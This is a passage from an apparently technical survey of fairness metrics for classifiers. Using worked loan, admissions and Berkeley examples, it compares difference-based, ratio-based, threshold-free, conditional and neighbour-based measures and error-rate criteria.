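- "Extended lift" in the work of Pedreschi and colleagues is a ratio of refusal rates, 1.21 in the loan table. The "elift ratio" in Žliobaitė's survey divides rates of favourable outcomes, which gives 0.71 for the protected group.

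The sign convention also varies. Subtracting the protected group's selection rate from the other group's gives +0.20 for the loan table, while *Access Denied* subtracts in the opposite order, which would give −0.20. In one of its case studies, however, a positive prediction means that a person is predicted to reoffend, so a positive difference means that the disadvantaged group is worse off, as +0.20 does for the loan applicants.

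Ratios have the same problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* covers one dataset in which the model predicts who will pass the bar exam and two in which it predicts who will default on a loan. A low ratio is bad for the protected group when the model predicts passing the exam, but a high ratio is bad for it when the model predicts default. A developer who requires the ratio to be at least 0.8 without checking what the model predicts could allow a lender to mark the protected group as likely defaulters at three times the rate of everyone else.

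### Same direction, different size

Pedreschi and colleagues point out that their seven measures always identify the same group as worse off. If p₁ is greater than p₂, the risk difference is positive, the risk ratio and odds ratio are above 1, and the impact ratio is below 1. The extended measures must identify the same group because the overall rate p lies between p₁ and p₂.

The size of the gap depends on the measure, as two examples show. In the first, a lender approves 1% of the protected group and 2% of the other group. In the second, it approves 98% and 99%, respectively. The normalised difference in the table below assumes groups of equal size.

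| Metric | 1% and 2% approved | 98% and 99% approved |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Risk ratio | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| Odds ratio | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Normalised difference | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If each group has 1,000 members, ten fewer people in the protected group get loans in both cases. The first case looks serious and the second trivial when measured by the impact ratio, and the reverse is true for the risk ratio. The risk difference, odds ratio and normalised difference are each the same in both cases, though a risk difference of 0.01 sounds small and an odds ratio of 2.02 sounds large.

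The same contrast occurs with real models. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed photographs of faces to models that process both images and text, and asked about hiring, crime and health. On the health questions, InternVL3 gave adverse answers, such as "sick", for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces. The gap is 0.8 percentage points, but the ratio is 9. Llama 3.2 gave adverse answers for 46.2% of women and 58.0% of men, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of 1.3. Khazaie and colleagues report both the gap and the ratio for this reason.

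However, the ratio of 9 depends heavily on a single answer. The test set has 171 Asian faces and six health questions with an adverse answer, so the 0.1% rate is one adverse answer out of 1,026. One more would have roughly halved the ratio but reduced the gap only from 0.8 to 0.7 points. *Beyond Internal Data* also warns that small shifts in the rates can greatly change a ratio, and it excludes scenarios with a ratio above 5 from its experiments.

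### Ranking cases by different measures

The choice of measure also affects which cases an investigator sees. Pedreschi and colleagues searched the German credit data for situations in which a protected group did badly, such as foreign workers who wanted credit for a particular purpose. They treated a bad-risk label as a refusal, ranked the situations by each measure and kept the top 1,000, since an investigator can examine only a limited number.

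They then checked how well each ranking could stand in for another. When they ranked by the risk ratio, the top case had a ratio of 9.52 and the 1,000th had 2.10. A good substitute would leave out only cases with ratios close to 2.10. The table shows the results of ranking by other measures.

| Ranked by | Highest risk ratio left out of the top 1,000 | Lowest risk ratio included |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 2.48 | 1.52 |
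| Risk difference | 6.26 | 1.40 |
| Impact ratio | 7.77 | 1.24 |

An investigator who took the top 1,000 cases by risk difference would have missed a group that was refused 6.26 times as often as its comparators. The 1,000th case had a risk difference of 0.199, so the missed group's risk difference was no larger, and the refusal rates were at most about 24% for the group and 4% for its comparators. Ranking by the risk ratio instead left out a case with a risk difference of 0.364 and included one with a difference of only 0.099.

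The odds ratio is the best substitute for the risk ratio because the two are almost equal when refusals are rare. But in the loan table, where refusals are common, the odds ratio is 2.33 and the risk ratio is 1.4.

The risk ratio and the impact ratio shared the fewest cases of any pair. The EU Court of Justice has put more emphasis on the risk ratio, which compares refusals, and US courts mainly use the impact ratio, which compares selection rates. Investigators who followed these two traditions would therefore examine largely different cases from the same files. The position in the UK is less clear, because Pedreschi and colleagues cite the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975 as referring to the risk difference, while Žliobaitė cites it as stating a ratio.

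How much the lists overlap depends on how small a case the investigator will consider. The main results include only cases that cover at least 2% of the data, or 20 people. At that minimum, the extended difference and extended chance gave almost the same list. When Pedreschi and colleagues lowered the minimum to 0.5%, even these two measures shared half their cases only once the lists had 500 or more entries. Rates based on so few people are also unreliable, and none of the seven measures corrects for random variation.

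### The effect of group sizes and approval rates

A good metric should arguably give the same result for the same degree of discrimination, regardless of group sizes or the number of loans. Žliobaitė tested this using artificial data with a known amount of discrimination.

Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership. To create 30% discrimination, for example, Žliobaitė selected 30% of the people at random and reassigned group membership among them so that the unprotected group had all the highest scores. The people with the highest scores overall then received favourable decisions. Žliobaitė varied the size of the protected group, the share of favourable decisions and the amount of discrimination, and averaged the results over 100 runs for each setting.

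The normalised difference recovered the true amount in every setting. The risk difference followed the trend but depended heavily on the balance of groups and decisions, as did mutual information. The impact ratio and odds ratio were very sensitive to imbalance, and all the ratios rose steeply when few people received the favourable decision.

The risk difference failed most strikingly when 90% of people belonged to the protected group and 90% of decisions were favourable. Discrimination could then be close to its maximum while the risk difference was close to zero. Among 10,000 loan applicants, for example, 9,000 would be approved and 1,000 would be in the unprotected group. A lender that favoured the unprotected group as much as possible would approve all 1,000 of its members and have 8,000 loans left for the 9,000 protected applicants. The selection rates would be 100% and 88.9%, so the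 risk difference cannot exceed about 0.11.

Whether the risk difference of 0.11 is misleading depends on what the metric is for. The normalised difference of 1 reflects the complete priority the lender gives one group. The risk difference is the better guide to how much an average member of the protected group loses, since eight out of nine people in that group still get a loan.

The normalised difference also succeeds partly because of how the simulation is designed. The simulation fully sorts a share of the people by group, which produces the maximum gap among them, and randomly mixes the rest, which produces no gap. It treats the sorted share as the amount of discrimination. The expected risk difference is therefore that share multiplied by d_max, so dividing by d_max must give back the share. The simulation shows that the risk difference and the ratios measure something other than the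 sorted share, but it cannot show that this share is the right definition of discrimination.

The same calculation shows why the ratios rise so fast. Suppose 90% of people are in the protected group, 10% of decisions are favourable and discrimination is 10%. The selection rates are 9% for the protected group and 19% for everyone else. The risk difference is 0.10, which matches the true amount, but the impact ratio is 0.47.

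In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) assumed no particular form of discrimination. They generated every possible table of true labels and predictions for two groups with 56 people in total, about 553 million tables, and computed six difference-based metrics on each. The distribution of the risk difference shifted with the sizes of the groups and the share of positive labels, as Žliobaitė's results would suggest, but it stayed symmetrical around zero, and the share of tables with no gap hardly changed. The risk difference was undefined only when one group was empty. The difference in true positive rates was undefined more often, because a group with no positive labels has no such rate. The analysis treats every table as equally likely, including those from very bad classifiers. In a follow-up on samples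 of 1,100 records from the Adult dataset, the risk difference was again among the most stable of the six metrics.

### Difference or ratio

In a survey, Žliobaitė recommends against ratios and generally recommends the normalised difference, with the plain risk difference as a simpler choice when groups and decisions are well balanced. One objection to ratios is that they rise steeply at low selection rates. Another is that they are asymmetric, since an impact ratio can fall only from 1 to 0 when the protected group is worse off but can rise without limit when it is better off. Brzezinski and colleagues follow Žliobaitė's advice and add that differences stay between −1 and 1 and seldom require division by zero.

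Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) conclude the opposite in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*. They prefer ratios unless the application gives a specific reason to use differences. They asked five sets of authors who had published at a fairness conference why they had trained their models with a difference, and all five said it was because earlier work had.

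Their main argument is mathematical. Let M₀ and M₁ be the rates for the two groups. The difference is |M₁ − M₀|, and the ratio gap is 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. These are related by

ratio gap = difference / max(M₀, M₁)

Because no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is at least as large as the difference. A ratio gap of at most 0.1 therefore guarantees a difference of at most 0.1, but the reverse is not true. In the loan table, the difference is 0.20 and the ratio gap is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40.

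The choice between the risk difference and the impact ratio matters most when selection rates are low. Suppose the lender can make only 20 loans to its 1,000 applicants and gives them all to the unprotected group. The selection rate is 3.3% for that group and zero for the protected group. The lender would meet a limit of 0.05 on the risk difference, even though nobody in the protected group gets a loan. Its impact ratio is zero, so it would fail any minimum ratio above zero.

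The choice of metric matters much less when both selection rates are far from zero. Yeh and colleagues derive the range of impact ratios possible for a given difference. If both rates lie between 0.30 and 0.50, a difference of 0.05 corresponds to an impact ratio between 0.86 and 0.90. If one rate can be as low as 0.01, the same difference could correspond to a ratio from 0.17 to 0.90.

They tested these relationships on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants, and LIAR, a collection of political statements labelled true or false. Among 1.5 million logistic regression models with random weights, those without access to the protected attribute tended to have small differences in false positive and false negative rates, but their ratio gaps ranged from 0 to 1. Ordinary models may therefore satisfy a limit on the difference anyway.

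The two approaches gave nearly the same results for models trained with a penalty on unfairness. With a Seldonian algorithm, which guarantees with high probability that a model meets its constraint, some models with small differences had large ratio gaps. The formula applies equally to selection rates, but all these experiments concern error rates and accuracy, so they do not show how often the problem arises with selection rates.

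Yeh and colleagues always divide the smaller rate by the larger, which removes the asymmetry that Žliobaitė objects to but also hides which group is worse off. The instability remains, as the single answer in the *FairLens* data illustrates. With few applicants or very low rates, whether a classifier meets a limit on the ratio may depend mostly on chance.

Ratios also depend on which outcome is compared, while the size of a difference does not. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 99% of the other, the difference is 0.01 for both approvals and refusals, but the ratio gap is about 0.01 for approvals and 0.50 for refusals. The rarer outcome will usually give the stricter constraint. False positive rates, which Yeh and colleagues discuss most, already count a harm that is usually rare, so the choice is clear. With selection rates, someone must decide whether to compare approval rates or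 refusal rates.

The two sides are closer than their recommendations suggest, because both rescale the risk difference. Yeh and colleagues' ratio gap divides it by the larger of the two selection rates, and Žliobaitė's normalised difference divides it by the largest gap that the number of approvals allows. A limit on either measure would rule out the lender with 20 loans. It would also prevent an evasion that the plain risk difference permits. If the lender with selection rates of 30% and 50% halved its approvals in each group, the rates would fall to 15% and 25%. The risk difference would halve to 0.10, but the impact ratio would stay at 0.6 and the normalised difference at 0.29.

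Something similar happens by accident. In an experiment on Adult, Žliobaitė trained a logistic regression with access to each person's sex. In the test data, 24.7% of people had high incomes, with a gap of 19.9 points between men and women. The classifier predicted a high income for only 20.2%, and the gap fell to 18.3 points, but the normalised difference rose from 0.54 to 0.61. With men making up about two-thirds of Adult, these figures imply that the impact ratio also worsened, from roughly 0.36 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at the raw gap would have concluded that training had slightly reduced the disparity.

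The plain risk difference suits cases where both outcomes are common and the aim is to limit how many people are affected. Multiplying it by the size of the protected group gives the group's shortfall in approvals, here 0.20 × 400 = 80. It is also simpler to constrain during training. When either outcome is rare, a ratio for that outcome or the normalised difference gives a more meaningful limit, provided there are enough cases to estimate it. Yeh and colleagues recommend reporting the difference alongside the ratio, which requires no extra data.

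### Dependence on the cut-off

Many classifiers give each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and approve those above a cut-off. All the metrics computed so far describe the decisions at one cut-off, so they can change when the lender moves it. Žliobaitė showed this by varying the cut-off of a single classifier trained on Adult. The risk difference fell towards zero as the classifier came close to accepting everyone or no one, even though the scores had not changed. The normalised difference was roughly constant over much of the range but also dropped at the extremes.

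In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that the risk difference is an unreliable measure of demographic parity because it depends on the cut-off. In one example, two members of one group have scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and two members of another have 0.45 and 0.65. With a cut-off of 0.5, one person from each group is approved and the risk difference is zero. With a cut-off of 0.6, only the person with 0.65 is approved, and the absolute risk difference is 0.5 (the paper gives 0.67, which appears to be a slip).

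Some researchers instead compare the groups' average scores, which does not require a cut-off. Han and colleagues show that this can fail too. Suppose five people in one group have scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and six people in another all have 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but if the lender approves everyone with at least 0.5, it approves one in five of the first group and all of the second.

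They propose two metrics that compare the whole distributions of scores:

- ABPC, the area between the probability density curves, is ∫|f₀(x) − f₁(x)|dx, where f₀ and f₁ describe how densely each group's scores cluster around x.
- ABCC, the area between the cumulative curves, is ∫|F₀(x) − F₁(x)|dx, where F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the shares of each group with scores up to x.

ABCC is the absolute risk difference averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, because the vertical distance between the cumulative curves at any cut-off is the absolute risk difference there. In the four-person example, this difference is 0.5 for cut-offs between 0.35 and 0.45 and between 0.55 and 0.65, and zero elsewhere, so ABCC is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. In the second example, where the average scores are equal, ABCC is 0.16. ABCC and ABPC are zero only if the two groups' score distributions are identical, which guarantees equal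 selection rates at every cut-off.

The two metrics can differ sharply. If everyone in one group scored 0.50 and everyone in the other scored 0.51, the distributions would not overlap and ABPC would take its maximum value of 2, but ABCC would be only 0.01. But ABCC depends on the scale of the scores, so squaring every score would change it without changing anyone's place in the ranking.

Han and colleagues also trained a neural network with a penalty on the difference in average scores. On the employment task from Folktables, the penalty made the averages for men and women almost equal, but their score distributions still differed. When the researchers re-evaluated existing fairness methods with the new metrics, they found a stronger conflict between fairness and accuracy than in earlier evaluations.

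Their criticism is strongest when the cut-off is likely to change, for example because a bank has more money to lend in some months than in others. If the lender always uses the same cut-off, a risk difference of zero at that cut-off does mean equal selection rates, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

Requiring equal distributions everywhere may also be excessive. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, object that it penalises gaps among people whose scores are too low to affect any decision. A company that offers discounts to customers who seem likely to leave will contact only those with high scores, so a difference between groups at the bottom of the scale has no effect. Removing it can still make the predictions worse. De Vos and colleagues therefore measure the area only from the lowest cut-off t that the company might use:

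ABCC_t = ∫ₜ¹ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|dx

In the four-person example with t = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A smaller range tends to give a smaller area, so values for different ranges are comparable only after dividing each by the width of its range. Here the width is 0.5, which gives an average gap of 0.10. The formula also includes very high cut-offs, but a lender that never uses them could exclude them in the same way.

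De Vos and colleagues note that a company that makes all its decisions in one batch can equalise selection rates afterwards by using a different cut-off for each group. Their method is for companies that decide continuously while their budgets change and would find it too costly to retrain the model for each new cut-off.

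## Comparing people in like circumstances: conditional and neighbour-based metrics

The risk difference counts the whole gap between groups, even when the groups differ in something a lender may lawfully consider, such as income. Conditional metrics sort applicants by such a factor and compare the groups within each category, or stratum. Neighbour-based metrics compare each applicant with the few people most like them.

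### Splitting the gap by income

Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the loan table fall into two income bands.

| Income | Protected group approved | Unprotected group approved |
|---|---|---|
| High | 66 of 100 (66%) | 264 of 400 (66%) |
| Low | 54 of 300 (18%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| All | 120 of 400 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |

The lender approves both groups at the same rate within each income band. The overall gap of 0.20 arises only because two-thirds of the unprotected group have high incomes, compared with a quarter of the protected group.

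Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), split the risk difference into a part that a chosen factor explains and a part that it does not:

explained = Σᵢ [P(eᵢ | unprotected) − P(eᵢ | protected)] × P*(approved | eᵢ)

unexplained = risk difference − explained

Each eᵢ is one category of the factor, in this case an income band. The square bracket measures how much more common that category is in the unprotected group. P* is the approval rate that everyone in the category would have had without discrimination, which they estimate as the plain average of the two groups' rates. For the loan table, the terms are:

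- High income: (400/600 − 100/400) × 0.66 = 0.417 × 0.66 = 0.275
- Low income: (200/600 − 300/400) × 0.18 = −0.417 × 0.18 = −0.075

They add up to 0.20, so income explains the whole gap and the unexplained difference is zero.

The same totals could also result from unequal treatment. Suppose the lender approved 48% of high earners and 24% of low earners in the protected group, but 60% and 30% in the other group. It would still approve 120 people in the protected group and 300 in the other. The average of the two groups' approval rates is now 54% for high earners and 27% for low earners, so the explained part is 0.417 × (0.54 − 0.27) = 0.1125, and 0.0875 remains unexplained.

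The unexplained difference is a weighted average of the gaps within the bands, where each band's weight is the mean of its shares in the two groups. In this second example, it is 0.458 × 0.12 + 0.542 × 0.06 = 0.0875. A gap against the protected group in one band can therefore cancel a gap in its favour in another, and an analyst who reports only the total will miss both.

### The choice of reference rate

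The estimate of P* matters because nobody observes what a lender would have done without discrimination. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders illustrate the problem using an invented university with two programmes. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine, and of 1,000 men, 800 apply to computer science. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, while computer science accepts 35% and 45%. Overall, the university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men. Under the formula, the choice of programme explains 12 points of this 22-point gap, and the other 10 are unexplained.

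If an analyst instead used each programme's actual acceptance rate for P* (17% for medicine and 43% for computer science), the explained part would rise to 15.6 points. But medicine's rate is low partly because the university discriminates against women and most applicants to medicine are women. Using that rate would count some of the discrimination as explained by choice of programme, which Žliobaitė and colleagues regard as a form of redlining.

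The plain average avoids this under a model of bias in which a decision maker scores every applicant on merit, then adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women, so that about as many men gain as women lose. If the bias takes another form, one group's rate alone may be the right reference. In the second loan example, using either group's rates instead of the average would put the unexplained difference anywhere from 0.075 to 0.10.

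### Berkeley and Simpson's paradox

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell examined the departments separately in a 1975 paper in *Science*. Four of 85 departments showed a significant bias against women and six showed one against men. After correcting for department, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants of either sex.

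The six largest departments, with 2,691 male and 1,835 female applicants, show how this happened.

| Department | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
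| All six | 100% | 100% | 45% | 30% |

Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and they received just over half of the men's applications but only 7% of the women's. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, recalculated the average admission rates as if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and got 39% for men and 43% for women. The formula for the unexplained difference gives a similar answer. Choice of department explains about 18 points, more than the whole gap of 14, which leaves about 3.5 points in women's favour. Almost all of this difference comes from department A.

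Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox: a pattern that holds within groups disappears or changes direction in the combined data. It can hide discrimination as well as falsely suggest it. If the women at the invented university mostly applied to computer science and the men to medicine, with the same acceptance rates as before, the university would accept 31% of women and 29% of men. Women would appear to have a small advantage, even though each programme accepted them at a rate 10 percentage points below men's. A limit of 0.05 on the risk difference would allow this, but the unexplained difference would still be 0.10.

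### Propensity strata

A real lender considers many factors besides income. An analyst can combine them by estimating each applicant's propensity, the probability of belonging to the protected group given their other features, and then sorting applicants into bins with similar propensities. Within each bin, the features used in the estimate should have roughly the same distribution for protected and unprotected applicants, so a remaining gap in decisions is not due to those features.

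Žliobaitė describes how Toon Calders and colleagues applied the method in 2013. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute, divided the estimates into five ranges and measured discrimination separately in each. They didn't combine the five results, although the formula for the unexplained difference could combine them. If income were the only feature in the loan example, high earners would have a propensity of 100/500 = 0.20 and low earners 300/500 = 0.60, so the strata would be the two income bands.

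Propensity strata treat every feature in the regression as a legitimate explanation, so including postcode would excuse redlining. If a feature almost identifies the group, most people's propensity estimates are close to 0 or 1, and few strata contain enough people from both groups to compare.

### Conditional demographic disparity

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a conditional metric for EU discrimination cases. It builds on demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals. (*Beyond Internal Data* uses the same name for the risk difference.) In the loan table, the protected group accounts for 280 of 580 refusals (48%) but 120 of 420 approvals (29%).

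Conditional demographic disparity compares the protected group's share of refusals with its share of approvals among people who share a chosen characteristic, such as income band. Among high earners, the protected group accounts for 34 of 170 refusals and 66 of 330 approvals, both 20%. Among low earners, it accounts for 246 of 410 refusals and 54 of 90 approvals, both 60%. The disparity disappears within each band, as it must when both groups have the same approval rate there. The metric therefore shows a gap in a band exactly when a comparison of approval rates does, though it expresses the size differently.

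The case for this metric is mainly about legal procedure. European courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence is relevant, and the legislation deliberately avoids fixed statistical tests. Wachter and colleagues accept this flexibility but observe that it has produced contradictory tests across Europe, and that people may never learn that an algorithm has disadvantaged them. They want every case to begin with the same statistics, in line with what they call the "gold standard" of the European Court of Justice for assessing potential discrimination. Judges would still interpret the result, so a developer who fixed a metric and a limit in code would take over part of the judges' job.

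### Who decides that a factor is legitimate?

Every conditional metric requires someone to decide which factors may explain a gap. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that decision to the law or to experts in the field, and their examples show why it can't be made from data alone. In a sample of the Adult dataset, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4, which seems a fair reason for some difference in income. The family-relationship feature explains much more of the gap, but largely because it reveals many people's sex.

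They also describe a large consultancy that screened job candidates using criminal records. The records correlated with race and so would have "explained" much of a racial gap in hiring. A court still found the practice discriminatory because it considered a past conviction irrelevant to the screening.

Income is a harder case because it's plainly relevant to a loan but may reflect discrimination by employers. Suppose that with equal pay, 200 members of the protected group would have had high incomes instead of 100. At its current rates, the lender would have approved 200 × 0.66 + 200 × 0.18 = 168 of the group's 400 members, or 42%, and the gap would have been 0.08. Discrimination in pay would then be responsible for 12 of the gap's 20 percentage points, none of which are included in the unexplained difference.

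A lender could reply that it did not set the wages and that a loan someone cannot repay harms the borrower too. On this view, employers are responsible for fixing unequal pay. This is a good answer to the accusation that the lender treats applicants unequally, but a weaker one for a government that wants to know whether the protected group can get credit, because its members are paid less and also get fewer loans. A lender might also rely on income more heavily than the risk of default requires. The resulting difference in approvals would still count as explained, since the formula takes the approval rates in each income band as given.

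The Berkeley case has the same structure. Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude from it that there was no discrimination. Bickel and his co-authors were more careful. They thought the admissions committees were fair on the whole, but that earlier education and socialisation had steered women towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. Conditioning on department shows that the committees were not responsible for most of the gap, but it does not show the same for the university or the school system. Some departments may also have been known to treat women badly, in which case the applicants' choice of department was partly a result of discrimination.

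Some researchers prefer to make such judgements explicit in a causal model. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), argue that criteria computed only from observed data cannot conclusively settle questions of fairness. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, object that existing methods fail to separate the effects of discrimination from what is merely correlated with it. An arrow from group to income in a causal model records the belief that group affects income, but it doesn't settle whether the lender may use income.

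The opposite choice is to let no correlated factor explain a difference in approval rates. Koray Mancuhan and Chris Clifton's "belift" ratio, as Žliobaitė describes it, divides the approval rate for protected people with particular redlining attributes by the rate for everyone. If income counts as a redlining attribute, the ratio for low earners in the protected group is 0.18/0.42 = 0.43, where 1 would mean no discrimination. Žliobaitė regards this strictness as a limitation, because a university whose female applicants preferred the more competitive programme would appear to discriminate if its programmes had different acceptance rates.

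### Missing factors and small strata

Even an undisputed list of factors is usually incomplete. In the second loan example, the unexplained 0.0875 might shrink if the files also recorded debts and the protected group owed more. But if protected applicants had fewer debts than others with the same income, equal approval rates of 66% would mean the lender was holding them to a higher standard. The Berkeley figures don't measure applicants' qualifications, so they can't rule out a higher standard for one group either.

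One practical reply is to ask the lender to justify an unexplained gap, since the lender holds the files and can name the missing factor. This helps when omitting a factor exaggerates the gap, but a lender has no reason to volunteer a factor that would reveal one.

Adding factors soon makes the strata too small. Two income bands, ten occupations and twenty districts give 400 combinations, with an average of 2.5 applicants each. Many would contain only one group, so P*, the average of the two groups' rates, could not be calculated for them. Estimates from strata with only a few people from each group are unreliable. Berkeley's department B had only 25 female applicants, so its five-point advantage for women amounts to about one person.

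Analysts can merge strata by clustering applicants on several features, as Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders did in a 2013 paper, or by using propensity ranges. But coarser strata group people who are less alike. Within the "high" income band, for instance, the protected group might still earn less than the others.

### Situation testing

Neighbour-based metrics do without fixed strata. In situation testing, as Binh Thanh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini implemented it for databases in 2011, the analyst finds the k most similar people to applicant i in each group and subtracts one approval rate from the other:

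diff(i) = (approved among k nearest unprotected)/k − (approved among k nearest protected)/k

The metric is the share of refused protected applicants for whom this difference reaches a threshold t:

f = (number of refused protected applicants with diff(i) ≥ t) / (number of refused protected applicants)

In the second loan example, the difference is about 0.12 for high earners and 0.06 for low earners if k is large and the analyst matches on income alone. The lender refused 280 protected applicants, 52 of them high earners. With a threshold of t = 0.10, only those 52 count as victims, so f is 19%. It would be 100% with a threshold of 0.05 and zero with one of 0.15, so f is hard to interpret unless the analyst reports the threshold and justifies it.

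A small k adds a great deal of noise. In the first example, the lender treats both groups identically within each income band. With k = 4, the difference can change only in steps of 0.25. If approvals within a band are otherwise random, about 31% of refused applicants will have more approvals among their four unprotected neighbours than among their four protected ones. Any threshold up to 0.25 would make these applicants appear to be victims by luck alone. A larger k reduces this noise but brings in less similar people.

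### Consistency

Consistency, from a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues, compares each person's prediction with those of the k nearest people from either group:

C = 1 − (1/(kN)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ|

N is the number of people, the inner sum runs over the k nearest neighbours of person i, and each ŷ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A score of 1 means everyone receives the same decision as all their neighbours.

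The formula can fail, as it does in the earlier example of two segregated districts, where the bank refuses everyone in one and approves everyone in the other. For any k up to 399, every neighbour comes from the same district, so every term |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| is zero. Consistency is therefore a perfect 1, even though the risk difference is at its maximum, also 1. Situation testing detects the disparity in the same data. It must use neighbours from the other group, however far away, so the difference is 1 for every refused applicant and f is 100%. The bank could object that those neighbours are not really similar because they live in a different district, but that objection depends on whether district is a legitimate reason for refusal.

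Consistency can also be low when there is no gap between groups. If both groups have approval rates of 66% in one band and 18% in the other, and decisions within each band are random, neighbours would often receive different decisions and the expected score would be only about 0.63. The metric detects arbitrary decisions, which may be unfair to individuals without disadvantaging a group.

### Use in training

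Researchers have used some of these metrics to shape classifiers, more often by correcting the training data than by constraining the optimisation. Žliobaitė and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to remove only the unexplained difference. "Local massaging" moves both groups' acceptance rates in each stratum to P* by relabelling the people closest to the borderline. At the invented university, it would relabel 40 rejected women as accepted and 10 accepted men as rejected in medicine. In computer science, it would accept 10 more women and reject 40 more men. The gap in the labels would fall from 22 points to the 12 that programme choice explains. "Local preferential sampling" reaches the same rates by deleting and duplicating borderline records.

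They compared these with the original methods, which aim for equal selection rates overall. On Adult, the original massaging method reduced the total gap to zero, but when they counted marital status as a legitimate explanation, this left an unexplained gap in favour of women. The same happened on a smaller scale with working hours and age, and with education level in the Dutch census data. Whether this is reverse discrimination or a proper correction depends on whether marital status is a legitimate explanation.

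Their method also fixes the acceptance rate in each stratum, because equal rates for the two groups within each stratum don't stop the overall gap from growing. Suppose a constraint required only that the loan classifier's unexplained difference be zero given income. In both groups, the classifier could approve 84% of high earners and no low earners. It would still make 420 loans, but the approval rates would be 21% for the protected group and 56% for the other. The risk difference would rise from 0.20 to 0.35, and all of it would count as explained by income. Requiring the rates in each band to stay at P*, or limiting the plain risk difference as well, would prevent this.

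The other metrics have had different uses:

- Propensity strata come closest to a constraint in the strict sense. Žliobaitė lists the 2013 work by Calders and colleagues, which concerns linear regression, among the methods that add constraints during learning.
- Luong, Ruggieri and Turini used situation testing to correct data. They changed the decisions for people whom the test identified as victims, then trained an ordinary classifier.
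- Zemel and colleagues used consistency to evaluate their models but did not include it in the training objective.
- Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as evidence for detecting discrimination, and not as a target for a learner.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, uses a related rule as a true constraint. It minimises loss on the condition that the difference between two people's chances of approval never exceeds the distance between them. This requires a distance for every pair of applicants, and if that distance were based on location, the bank could again refuse everyone in one of the segregated districts.

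## Choosing between equal decisions and equal errors

A lender accused of refusing too many people from one group often answers that those people would not have repaid. The risk difference cannot test this claim, because it uses only group membership and decisions. Other metrics also use the true label, here whether an applicant would repay, to compare how often the classifier is right about each group.

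Suppose 160 of the 400 protected applicants in the loan table and 360 of the 600 others would repay. The groups' base rates of repayment are then 40% and 60%. The lender's decisions divide as follows.

| | Protected group | Unprotected group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 104 | 234 |
| Would repay, refused | 56 | 126 |
| Would default, approved | 16 | 66 |
| Would default, refused | 224 | 174 |
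| Total | 400 | 600 |

### Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two criteria based on true labels. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Equalised odds, the separation criterion, also requires equal false positive rates, so that the same holds for applicants who would default. Under equalised odds, P(ŷ = 1 | y, s) does not depend on the group s for either value of the label y, 1 or 0. Predictive parity, a form of sufficiency, requires equal precision, the share of approved applicants who repay.

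| Rate | Protected group | Unprotected group | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 120/400 = 30% | 300/600 = 50% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | 104/160 = 65% | 234/360 = 65% | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |
| False positive rate | 16/240 = 6.7% | 66/240 = 27.5% | Equalised odds |
| Precision | 104/120 = 86.7% | 234/300 = 78% | Predictive parity |

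The classifier meets equal opportunity exactly and fails the other three criteria. Among applicants who would default, it approves those from the unprotected group about four times as often as those from the protected group. It correctly classifies 82% of protected applicants but only 68% of unprotected applicants.

Calibration applies to scores instead of decisions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have a positive label, whichever group they belong to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the score to equal that likelihood, so that 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay.

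Calibrated scores don't guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a lender approves 100 people from each of two groups, all with scores of 0.9 or 0.6. If 80 people in the first group have a score of 0.9 but only 20 in the second do, the expected precision is 84% for the first group and 66% for the second.

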